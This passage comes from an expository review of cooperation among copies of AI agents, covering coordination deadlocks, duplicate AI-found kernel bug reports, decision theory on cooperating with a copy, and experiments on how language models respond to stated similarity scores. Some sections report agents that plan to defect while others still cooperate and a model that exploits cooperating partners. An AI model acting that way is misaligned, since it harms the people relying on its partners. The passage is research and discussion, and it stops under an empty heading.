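*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studied a purer case, the dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both forks beside it to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and nobody can eat. When copies of one model filled all five seats and acted at the same time without messages, the share of runs ending in deadlock ranged from 25% (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Five simple programs that picked their actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs. Those programs were also identical to one another, so the problem comes from agents being predictable as well as identical.

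Something similar has happened outside the laboratory, among people who use AI to look for security bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer quoted by Willison (2026), reported that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week, then about ten, and by early 2026 five to ten a day. Most of the recent reports were correct, but every day two people would report the same bug, which he said had "never happened before". *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, by kernel developer Greg KH (2026), describes different groups reporting the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

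Some of this duplication would have happened anyway. Going from 10 reports a week to between 35 and 70 multiplies the number of pairs of reports, and so the chances for a duplicate, by roughly 12 to 49. Researchers also tend to find the same easy bugs. Still, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* describes bugs found with AI as surfacing "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", which is hard to explain by volume alone.

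Similar tools create a security problem as well as wasted effort. Developers normally keep a serious bug secret until they have a fix, which works only if nobody else is likely to find it first. If several researchers with similar tools find it in one day, an attacker can too. The documentation therefore tells people to treat any bug found with AI as already public, but not to publish a working demonstration of it.

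### Randomising, assigning roles and talking

Copies could clash less often by choosing at random, but language models are not very good at this by themselves. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies that did this clashed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were just told to differ. Truly random picks from lists of that length would have clashed about 2% of the time. When one copy picked from its list and the other just tried to differ, they clashed 4% of the time, as rarely as people did, probably in part because they were following different procedures.

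An agent that can run code can use a proper random number generator, but it still needs enough options. If 30 agents each add a random number from 1 to 1,000 to their branch name, there is a 36% chance that at least two share a name. With numbers up to a million, the chance is below 0.05%. Two agents choosing randomly between only two options will clash half the time, however good their generator is, so they need to be able to notice a clash and try again. Randomising is also wrong when the agents are supposed to match, so they first have to recognise which kind of task they face.

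Hasan and BusiReddyGari compared several remedies for the deadlocks of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that got stuck most often:

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered agents start with the right fork, odd-numbered with the left | 0% | 0.73 |

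Each successful remedy had only 20 runs, so the true rate of deadlock could be as high as 16%, and nobody has shown that the remedies work equally well on the other models. The differences in speed are still informative. Random waiting prevents deadlock but involves a lot of waiting. The rule based on seat numbers, which amounts to assigning roles, was the fastest and required only one extra paragraph in the prompt.

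Someone has to assign roles, or the agents need at least a label that they all know and interpret the same way. Roles also settle only who does what. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, some groups were told in their prompts which teams to form, and others had one agent as chief executive. Neither arrangement made much difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model had more effect on how the agents worked together. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents often made conflicting edits to the same files and then abandoned the changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

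Taking turns can replace roles in some tasks, since an agent that sees what the others have done can choose a different action. In the dining philosophers problem, it ended the deadlocks for three of the five models. But Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of runs, mostly because its agents kept waiting.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on practices and protocols, but the single round of messages at the philosophers' table shows why a forum may not be enough. Copies that would all take the left fork may also all announce that they will, so they need further rounds in which some of them change their plans. Three rounds took four to five times as many model calls, and the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

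Some evidence suggests that a forum helps agents specialise. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for security bugs. The agents built their own tools and took up different specialities. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 bugs, compared with 21 for separate agents that each had a section of code to search. But the group used about four times as much computation and also searched code that the separate agents weren't told to cover. Within the core code, both methods used about the same amount of computation per bug, so specialising did not clearly make the search more efficient there.

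All these remedies are easiest for a company that runs its own team of copies, because it can number them, write the rule and set up the forum before they start. Agents that meet while working for different companies have nobody to do that. Kernel developers could set a rule for everyone who reports to their list, but they couldn't stop the reporters from looking for bugs in the same places.

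## Why a similar partner can be a reason to cooperate

Copies' tendency to make the same choices hinders them when they divide up work, but it could help them in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two exact copies of an agent play the game once, with the same instructions. They cannot communicate, but each knows that the other is a copy. According to the third step of the five-step argument, they have a reason to cooperate that unrelated agents would lack. Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether that is true.

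### The case for defecting, and Hofstadter's reply

The usual case for defecting is the dominance argument. Suppose the other copy cooperates with probability *p*. With the same payoffs as before, an agent that cooperates gets 2 or 0, which averages 2*p*. One that defects gets 3 or 1, which averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is therefore better for the agent by 1 whatever *p* is, although cooperating would give its partner 2 more. On this argument, learning that the partner is a copy may change the agent's estimate of *p*, but it shouldn't change the choice.

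Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, rejected this conclusion in essays collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He argued that if two players face the same problem and both reason correctly, they will reach the same answer, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, they should cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality. On this view, the dominance argument goes wrong by using the same *p* for both choices. For exact copies, *p* is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, so cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1.

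Hofstadter meant his argument to apply to any two sufficiently rational players, which requires that good reasoning always lead to the same answer. The argument doesn't need that assumption for copies, which will choose alike even if they reason badly, as long as they do so in the same way.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about which calculation should guide the choice. According to causal decision theory, an agent should count only what its choice causes. It can't influence its partner, so it should hold *p* fixed and defect. According to evidential decision theory, it should also count what its choice indicates, and take the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Learning that it had cooperated would be good news, because its copy would have cooperated too.

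The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. Before the player chooses, a very reliable predictor puts $1 million in the closed box, but only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with much more money. Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar partner closely resembles this problem, with the partner's choice in place of the prediction.

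Defenders of evidential decision theory point out that people who follow it do better in both problems. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding people with a certain disposition, and that leaving $1,000 behind achieves nothing because the closed box is already full or empty when the player chooses.

Causal theorists also have a well-known counterexample. Suppose that smoking were harmless, but that one gene caused both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Quitting would be evidence that a smoker lacked the gene, but it wouldn't change their genes, so it seems absurd to quit for the sake of that evidence. One evidential reply is that smokers already know how much they like cigarettes, so they learn nothing more about their genes by deciding whether to quit. But an agent facing its copy can't be sure what the copy will do until it decides what to do itself, so its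 decision does give it new information.

Philosophers have not resolved this dispute, and better information about AI agents won't resolve it, because a causal decision theorist can accept that two copies always choose alike and still recommend defecting. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) offer their theory of cooperation between similar agents mainly as a description of how language models behave. They doubt that they can settle how an ideally rational agent should decide.

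### Policies that respond to a measure of difference

If other agents can detect how an agent makes decisions, then the design its developer chooses before release affects how they treat it, and even a causal decision theorist has to count that effect. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the philosophical dispute by taking the developer's perspective instead of the agent's.

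Earlier work assumed that each agent could read its partner's source code. A program can then cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against every other program. If two principals both submit this program, their agents cooperate, and neither principal gains by submitting a different one. But agents can rarely inspect each other so fully, and an agent that runs on a neural network would have to process another network at least as large as itself. Oesterheld and colleagues instead give their agents only one number.

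In their model, two principals each submit a policy, a rule for choosing an action. Each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, and then cooperates or defects. The simplest policies cooperate only if the number is no higher than a threshold. In one example, the number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each policy. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The policy with the lower threshold cooperates only when its noise is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time. The other cooperates half the time.

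If both principals submit a threshold of 1, there is no gap and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate. A principal can make its agent defect more often only by lowering its threshold, but this opens a gap, which makes the partner defect more often too. The table shows what happens if the partner's threshold stays at 1. The last column uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the second-to-last column, cooperating gives the partner 3 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is worth 3 and defecting against a cooperator is worth 4.

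| Own threshold | Own agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Own payoff if cooperating gives the partner 3 | Own payoff if it gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A principal loses by lowering its threshold at all when the benefit is the larger of the two. With the smaller benefit, it neither gains nor loses until the threshold falls below 0.5, so full cooperation is only barely stable.

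Mutual defection is also stable. If both thresholds are zero or lower, the agents defect even against exact copies, and neither principal gains by changing its policy alone. Two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 also form an equilibrium, in which the agents cooperate some of the time. So information about similarity makes cooperation possible here but doesn't rule out worse equilibria.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also contains a folk theorem, which in game theory is a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. For every outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the other player tried to minimize its payoff, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the amount each player can secure is 1. A single number can therefore support all the cooperation that full access to source code can. To prove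 the theorem, one picks the two policies that the principals are supposed to submit, and defines the difference as 0 if they submit those policies and 1 if either submits something else. Each policy plays its part in the outcome when it receives a 0 and punishes the other player when it receives a 1.

The theorem shows only which outcomes some similarity measure could support, and that measure may not be a sensible one. For example, the theorem allows an outcome where one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, with average payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. The measure that supports this outcome is odd because it treats a policy as more different from its own copy than from the other agent's policy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such unequal results disappear if the measure meets a few conditions, including that it treats the players alike and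 never rates another policy as closer than a copy. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibria then give both players the same payoff. If one player were getting less, its principal could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, agents may not learn to reach it. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, with each network adapting to the other in turn. Every network received a measure of how different the two were. Pairs that started from random settings generally ended up defecting. The researchers also tested 28 pairs of networks that they had first trained to do well against both their own copies and random opponents. Of these pairs, 26 reached an equilibrium with some cooperation, and on average the networks gained a little over half of what was possible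 beyond mutual defection. The outcome therefore depended on whether training had prepared the networks to use the measure of difference.

### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu and colleagues return to the agent's point of view and ask how its choice should depend on its similarity to its partner. Their similarity score, *b*, is an agent's estimate of the chance that its partner would make the same change of strategy as itself. Suppose both agents are following the same strategy, and one considers switching to another. In standard game theory, that agent assumes its partner will not switch. Here, it expects its partner to make the same switch with probability *b*, and otherwise to keep the current strategy. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, given this expectation, neither agent can raise its expected payoff by switching.

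When *b* is 0, a similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone. When *b* is 1, each agent expects the other to do whatever it does, so it compares only the outcomes in which both do the same, and the equilibrium is the one that is best for them.

Two short calculations give the threshold between these extremes for the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose both agents are defecting and getting 1 each. An agent that switches to cooperating gets 2 if its partner also switches and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 2*b*. Switching is better if 2*b* is more than 1, which means *b* must be more than 1/2.

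Now suppose both are cooperating and getting 2 each. An agent that switches to defecting gets 1 if its partner also switches and 3 if its partner doesn't, which averages 3 − 2*b*. This is more than 2 only if *b* is below 1/2. So mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

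The threshold is what an agent gives up by cooperating divided by what its partner gains. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 and can expect to gain 2*b*, because its partner's cooperation is worth 2 and accompanies its own with probability *b*. If cooperation gave the partner 5 instead of 2, a score above 1/5 would be enough, and if it gave 10, a score above 1/10. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

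The threshold also depends on what a partner does when it doesn't follow. It remains 1/2 if the partner then chooses independently, whether it usually cooperates or usually defects. But if the partner then always does the opposite, cooperating gives 2*b* and defecting gives 3 − 2*b*, so *b* must exceed 3/4 for cooperating to be better.

Similarity can also help in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game, in which each agent gains by offering slightly lower quality than the other. Kundu and colleagues analyse a pricing game with the same structure. An agent that drops one level from the top quality gains 1 if its partner stays and loses 1 if its partner follows, so on average it gains nothing by dropping once *b* reaches 1/2. When *b* is above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both agents to offer the top quality.

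For *b* between 2/9 and 1/2, the service game has no similarity equilibrium. At the lowest quality, an agent would rather switch to the highest quality and hope that its partner does the same, but at any other quality it would rather undercut its partner. The theory therefore does not predict what the agents will do. This is a limitation, because scores in this range are plausible for agents that are related but not copies.

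### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

An agent still needs a way to estimate its similarity score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent uncertain about itself could infer how similar it is to others.

A standard learning agent updates its hypotheses about its surroundings when it observes something, but it doesn't count its own actions as evidence about anything else. An embedded agent considers hypotheses about a whole world that includes itself. It doesn't know exactly which algorithm it is running, so it can learn about that algorithm from its own choices. If its partner may be running the same algorithm, those choices also tell it something about its partner.

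Suppose the agent believes there is a probability *c* that its partner is a copy, and that otherwise the partner is a stranger whose choice is unrelated to the agent's. By cooperating, the agent gives up 1 and expects to gain 2*c*, so cooperation is worthwhile when *c* exceeds 1/2. The threshold is the same as for *b*, but here the agent can revise its estimate of *c* as it gathers evidence.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. Suppose two agents are copies, but each starts out only 10% confident of it, so both defect. Suppose also that a stranger has an even chance of defecting in any round, while a copy would always make the same choice as the agent. Mutual defection therefore raises each agent's confidence that it faces a copy, to 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. Both cooperate from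 the fifth round on.

Mutual defection may also provide too little evidence for the agents to start cooperating. If 30% of strangers always defect, then no amount of mutual defection can raise two copies' confidence that they are facing a copy from 10% to more than 27%, and they keep defecting forever. To eventually cooperate, they would need to start out more than 23% confident. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the starting confidence should be high, because a world with two copies of one algorithm takes about half as long to describe as a world with two different ones, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. That rule is reasonable for an ideal agent that knows nothing else, but a deployed agent usually knows something about which other agents it is likely to meet, and should rely on that instead.

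In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one for it, given how the agents' choices actually depend on each other. Mutual cooperation between exact copies meets this definition, but only with an added assumption about defection. If both copies always cooperate, they never observe what would happen if one of them defected. The theory therefore adds a tiny probability that both defect together, then lets that probability shrink to zero. An agent considering defection then expects its copy to defect too, so it prefers to cooperate.

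So the result depends on an assumption about a choice that neither agent makes. The assumption is well founded for exact copies, but agents in general could hold many different beliefs about actions they never take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents also have to learn what their actions are worth, any fixed pattern of behaviour can be stable under suitable beliefs, such as a false belief that every alternative would be disastrous. The same is true of standard agents. If an embedded agent starts out convinced that its partner's algorithm is unrelated to its own, the theory again predicts the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma played once means defecting.

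Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on evidential decision theory because it allows more cooperation and because it suits models that learn which events go together rather than what would happen if someone intervened. Allowing more cooperation is no evidence that an agent ought to reason this way. The resemblance to real models is a better argument, but mainly for using the theory to describe them. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way and proposes that the embedded equilibrium replace the Nash equilibrium as an account of how agents built on large pretrained models behave.

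### Larger groups

With more than two agents, similarity gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose *n* agents each have the same similarity score *b* towards every other, and one of them considers switching to the strategy that would be best if everyone used it. The chance that all the others switch too is *b* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times, or *bⁿ⁻¹*. From this, Kundu and colleagues derive a limit on how much an agent can lose in a similarity equilibrium, compared with the best outcome in which all do the same:

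maximum loss = *R* × (1 − *bⁿ⁻¹*)

Here *R* is the difference between the best and worst payoffs the agent could get in the game. With *b* = 0.9, the limit is 10% of *R* for two agents and 19% for three. For ten agents, 0.9⁹ is about 0.39, so the limit is about 61%. Ten agents would need a *b* of almost 0.99 to bring the limit down to 10%.

This is an upper limit, not a prediction, because it assumes that an agent gets the worst possible payoff whenever even one other agent fails to switch. The real consequences are often much milder. For example, suppose ten agents can each pay one unit into a common fund, which grows by some factor before they divide it equally. With *b* = 0.9, an agent that contributes expects about eight of the other nine to contribute too. If the fund grows by more than about 10%, full contribution is the only similarity equilibrium, and the agents lose nothing.

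The limit is more realistic when one agent can prevent everyone from benefiting. Suppose ten agents share a computer system that works only if all of them restrict their requests. A working system is worth 10 to each agent, and restricting requests means giving up 4. If nobody is restricting requests, each agent thinks there is a 0.39 probability that all the others would join if it started. Starting would therefore bring an average benefit of 3.9, slightly less than the 4 it would give up, so it doesn't start. All ten get 0 when they could have had 6. Since possible payoffs range from −4 to 6, each agent loses 60% of the range.

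Even this calculation may be too pessimistic for copies of one model, because it assumes that each of the other agents decides independently whether to follow. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that all ten are exact copies and will act together. If one agent restricts its requests, the chance that all nine others do the same is then 90% rather than 39%, so it will readily start.

### What an agent needs to know about its partner

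An agent can't rely on any of this without credible evidence of similarity. A partner that intends to defect gains if others believe it is a copy of them, so its own claim to be one is weak evidence. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, if the policies receive the same number whatever the principals submit, the only equilibria are those of the original game. They suggest that a mediator could provide a trustworthy number, or that agents might be able to see that the same code produced them both. According to Kundu and colleagues, two agents that share a model match exactly only if they also have the same instructions, the same surrounding software, and weights compressed in the same way.

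The agents also need corresponding roles, or it isn't clear what "doing the same" means. Kundu and colleagues define the similarity equilibrium only for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. The folk theorem and the embedded equilibrium cover other games too, but someone has to specify which choice by a seller, for example, corresponds to which choice by a buyer. Copies that serve different people may also disagree about which outcome is best.

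Finally, the agents must be similar in the decision they face. Two copies may always pick the same name for a code branch but play a prisoner's dilemma differently, because one copy's principal has asked for ruthless bargaining and the other's hasn't. Kundu and colleagues point out that a similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about how the partner will behave strategically.

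Even a high agreement rate in the prisoner's dilemma itself can be misleading. Suppose two unrelated agents each cooperate one time in ten, independently of each other. They make the same choice 82% of the time because both usually defect, but their similarity score is 0. An agent that mistook the 82% for *b* would cooperate, and nine times out of ten it would get nothing. A better estimate of *b* is the partner's cooperation rate when the agent cooperates minus the partner's cooperation rate when the agent defects. Both rates are 10% here, so the estimate is 0.

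## How language models treat partners they take to be similar

The baseline for measuring any effect of similarity is how language models treat a partner they know nothing about. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told each model to maximise its own points. The recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.072. The exception was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the fourth.

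The pairings included copies of the same model, so copies of recent models also defected against each other, without being told that they were facing a copy. The instruction to maximise points probably contributed, since an agent whose principal wanted it to be considerate might cooperate with anyone. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the argument's third step, in which shared weights produce cooperation even if the agents don't know they are alike.

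### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Kundu and colleagues told models in a prisoner's dilemma that the other agent's decision-making was "X% similar to yours", that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points, and that the other agent had the same information. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers from each of nine models at every step. A shorter prompt had failed because some models interpreted "similar" as referring to style or values, while others interpreted it as the chance that the two answers would match.

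| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at first, then an abrupt switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at first, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at first, full cooperation at high scores |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
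| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The first six models in the table all reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. Each step had only ten answers, and a model with a true cooperation rate of 75% would cooperate in all ten about 6% of the time. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because the six models also kept cooperating at higher similarity scores.

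These models seem to have calculated whether cooperating was worthwhile, since 60% was the first score above the theoretical threshold of 1/2 for these payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the value of a partner's cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, which lowers the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made little difference to the models' behavior. Gemini switched most abruptly when it had the most time to reason, defecting below 50% and cooperating above it.

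The models' written reasoning fits this too. A separate model searched it for 17 kinds of justification and found that the models nearly always appealed to their own payoff. Superrational arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. Concern for the players' total welfare was rare. This is to be expected from models told to maximise their own points, but it means this kind of cooperation lasts only as long as a model expects to earn more points by cooperating.

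### Why some models defect against a copy

GPT 5.4 mini defected even when told that its partner was 100% similar. In one answer, it worked out that defecting was better whatever the partner did, and concluded that since both players reasoned the same way, both would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument at 100%. At 80%, some of its answers compared an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, which assumes that the partner will make the same choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Haiku's cooperation may have fallen sharply at the highest similarity scores because the more similar the partner is, the more natural it is to assume that it will also find the argument for defecting convincing.

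That prediction is correct for two copies of GPT 5.4 mini, which will both defect and get 1 each. Two copies of Gemma that know they are identical also predict each other correctly, but they will both cooperate and get 2 each. So even when an agent knows its partner is a copy, its choice depends on whether it reasons as evidential or causal decision theory recommends.

Researchers have also asked models about problems where the two theories disagree. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this trend in 2025. The correlation is much stronger among Anthropic's models than among OpenAI's, and nobody has established its cause. Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini are both small models, so larger models from the same families may well respond more to similarity,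 although answers to these problems are only indirect evidence of how a model will act.

This trend is consistent with the near-total defection in CoopEval, because even an agent that follows evidential decision theory defects if it thinks its partner's choice is unrelated to its own. If the trend continues, future models may still defect against unknown partners while cooperating more with partners they believe to be similar. Their beliefs about their partners, and the grounds for those beliefs, would then matter more than they do now.

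### Larger groups and other games

Adding a third player made cooperation much harder. In Kundu and colleagues' public goods game, three players each had one unit to keep or contribute. Contributions grew by half and were divided equally among the players, so each got 1.5 if all contributed and 1 if none did. Only one of the five models tested, Gemini, contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%. Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma did so only at 100% similarity.

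Kundu and colleagues suggest as an explanation that if each of the two other players is 50% similar, the chance that both follow is only 25%. But this game doesn't require both to follow, because every contribution helps a little. A player that contributes gives up one unit and gets back half a unit from its own contribution and half from each other player who follows. With a similarity score of *b*, its expected gain is *b* − 1/2, so the threshold is 1/2, as it is for two players. If the suggested explanation is right, the models were too pessimistic. But pessimism wouldn't explain why DeepSeek still mostly kept its unit at 100% similarity, where there is nothing to estimate because either everyone contributes or nobody does.

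Adding players also gives a selfish strategy more chances to spread. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated populations in which agents copy whichever strategies earn the most. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low payoffs for everyone. When a single model supplied all the strategies, the group's welfare depended heavily on which model it was.

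Low similarity scores can also cause harm. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 0 if they both swerve, and both get −10 if they both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. With no information about similarity, the models typically swerved 90% of the time, and most similarity scores made them swerve more often. But Gemma always went straight when told that its partner was 0% similar. Some of the models reasoned that a completely different partner would do something else, so going straight was safe. Two copies of Gemma that both received this false score would crash every time.

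### Scores that carry no information

Kundu and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma again with five models, this time telling them which test had supposedly produced the similarity score. Seven of the tests were published benchmarks, covering subjects from expert knowledge and moral dilemmas to everyday interests, such as how much one would like to drive a bus. An eighth used the models' choices in the similarity experiment itself. The last two compared coin tosses or die rolls randomly assigned to each agent by an outside process, so a high score gave no information about either agent.

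The models mostly responded to the similarity score and ignored its source. Gemini and Haiku cooperated based on matching coin tosses, even though the prompt described the test and encouraged them to consider its relevance. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, yet when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

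Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. Wording also mattered. When the prompt stated how different the partner was, such as 20% different instead of 80% similar, Gemma defected unless the difference was zero.

Haiku was the least consistent. Its cooperation rose and then collapsed under the original wording, rose steadily when the prompt named a test, and disappeared when the prompt mentioned difference, so no single curve shows how Haiku generally treats similar partners. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini changed much less when the wording switched from similarity to difference, but GPT 5.4 mini was steady only because it always defected.

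### Measured similarity and self-judged similarity

Kundu and colleagues also computed real similarity scores for five models from four developers. They used 150 questions from each of four benchmarks: a personality test, a set of moral dilemmas, a set of problems like Newcomb's, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The measured score was how often two models' answers agreed. For the self-judged score, a model read another model's answers and explanations and estimated how similar they were to each other, without seeing its own answers or knowing what the estimate was for.

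Agreement rates on the exam were much lower than the other scores, nearly all of which fell between 62% and 99%. The responsive models start to cooperate in roughly that range. But a high agreement rate on a personality test is weak evidence that two models will choose alike in a dilemma.

The self-judged scores depended more on the judging model than on the model being judged. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests a reason. It compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they actually did in nine evaluations. The correlation was only 0.04 when models described themselves, and 0.24 when they could see the exact test items. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. A model that judges its similarity to another may therefore be comparing the other's answers with a general picture of an AI assistant,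 which fits almost any current model fairly well.

Tewolde concludes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents tend to overestimate how similar they are to other models. Explanations probably make the overestimate worse, since models trained on overlapping text tend to justify their answers in similar language. When the judging models saw only the answers, their similarity estimates fell.

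The five models then played the prisoner's dilemma, each seeing only a score. Kundu and colleagues report average payoffs, which can be converted into rates of cooperation. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so it adds 1 to the pair's total. An average payoff of 1.73 therefore means that the agents cooperated 73% of the time.

| Test behind the score | Cooperation with measured scores | Cooperation with self-judged scores |
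|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% |
| Problems like Newcomb's | 43% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% |

These rates are far above the near-zero cooperation that the recent models showed without a score. They also depend heavily on the choice of test, and not in a sensible way. Newcomb-like problems are the most relevant of the four tests, since some of them are almost exactly about how to treat a similar partner, yet they produced less cooperation than a personality test. On the exam, models got low similarity scores because they answered hard academic questions differently, and so they defected. But their answers in mathematics are weak evidence of what they would do in a dilemma.

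Cooperation was highest, at 80%, when the models judged their similarity only from explanations given on the personality test. That matches binding contracts, the most effective method in CoopEval, which recovered 80% of the possible gain from cooperation. The rates of 71% to 73% in the table would rank second, just above letting a third party choose for the agents, which recovered about 70%. The comparison is rough because the CoopEval figures average over four dilemmas and a partly different set of models, while the similarity figures come from the prisoner's dilemma alone.

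High average cooperation can also hide exploitation. GPT 5.4 mini ignored similarity throughout the earlier tests. If it never cooperated here either, the cooperation rate could reach at most 80%, and only if the other four models always cooperated. In that case, if each model met all five equally often, including its own copy, GPT 5.4 mini would average 2.6 points and the other four would average 1.6. A person choosing an agent by its results would pick the defector, and if enough people did so, cooperation would disappear. The cooperators could learn from the number that their partner had given similar answers on a test, but not whether it would respond to the number as they did.

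### Learning from a partner's record

An agent might do better by watching how its partner behaves. In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, agents built on large pretrained models had to infer similarity without being given a score. Some could see the full history of their games with the partner, while others could see how they and the partner had each played against the same set of other characters. Agents that planned ahead consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, where standard game theory predicts mutual defection.

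Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their theory of embedded agents. When such an agent finds during planning that it is inclined to cooperate, it treats this as evidence that a partner that has behaved similarly will cooperate too.

Ordinary reciprocity can also produce cooperation between agents that have a history of dealing with each other, because each has something to lose if the other retaliates. In CoopEval, repeating the game raised the average payoff from 0.072 to 0.587 without any mention of similarity. The games against other characters are therefore a better test of the theory, because they let two agents learn that they are alike without having dealt with each other. An agent that learned only that its partner was generous would have no selfish reason to cooperate, because it could exploit that generosity by defecting.

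In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, similar behaviour sharply reduced the agents' rewards. The agents could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy, which led them to defect at the same time. Each may have planned to cooperate for most of the game and then defect while the others were still cooperating. An agent that defects alone gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, but if all of them defect, each gets 1. An agent that expected the others to share its plan would have seen that defecting gained it nothing.

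The two results are compatible if similarity helps agents cooperate only when they take it into account. Anthropic's agents clearly behaved alike and could talk to each other, but that wasn't enough to keep them cooperating. A company therefore can't assume that copies of the same model will cooperate. It would have to test them in the kind of dilemma they will face, preferably in groups as large as the ones it plans to use.

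### Strangers who count as similar

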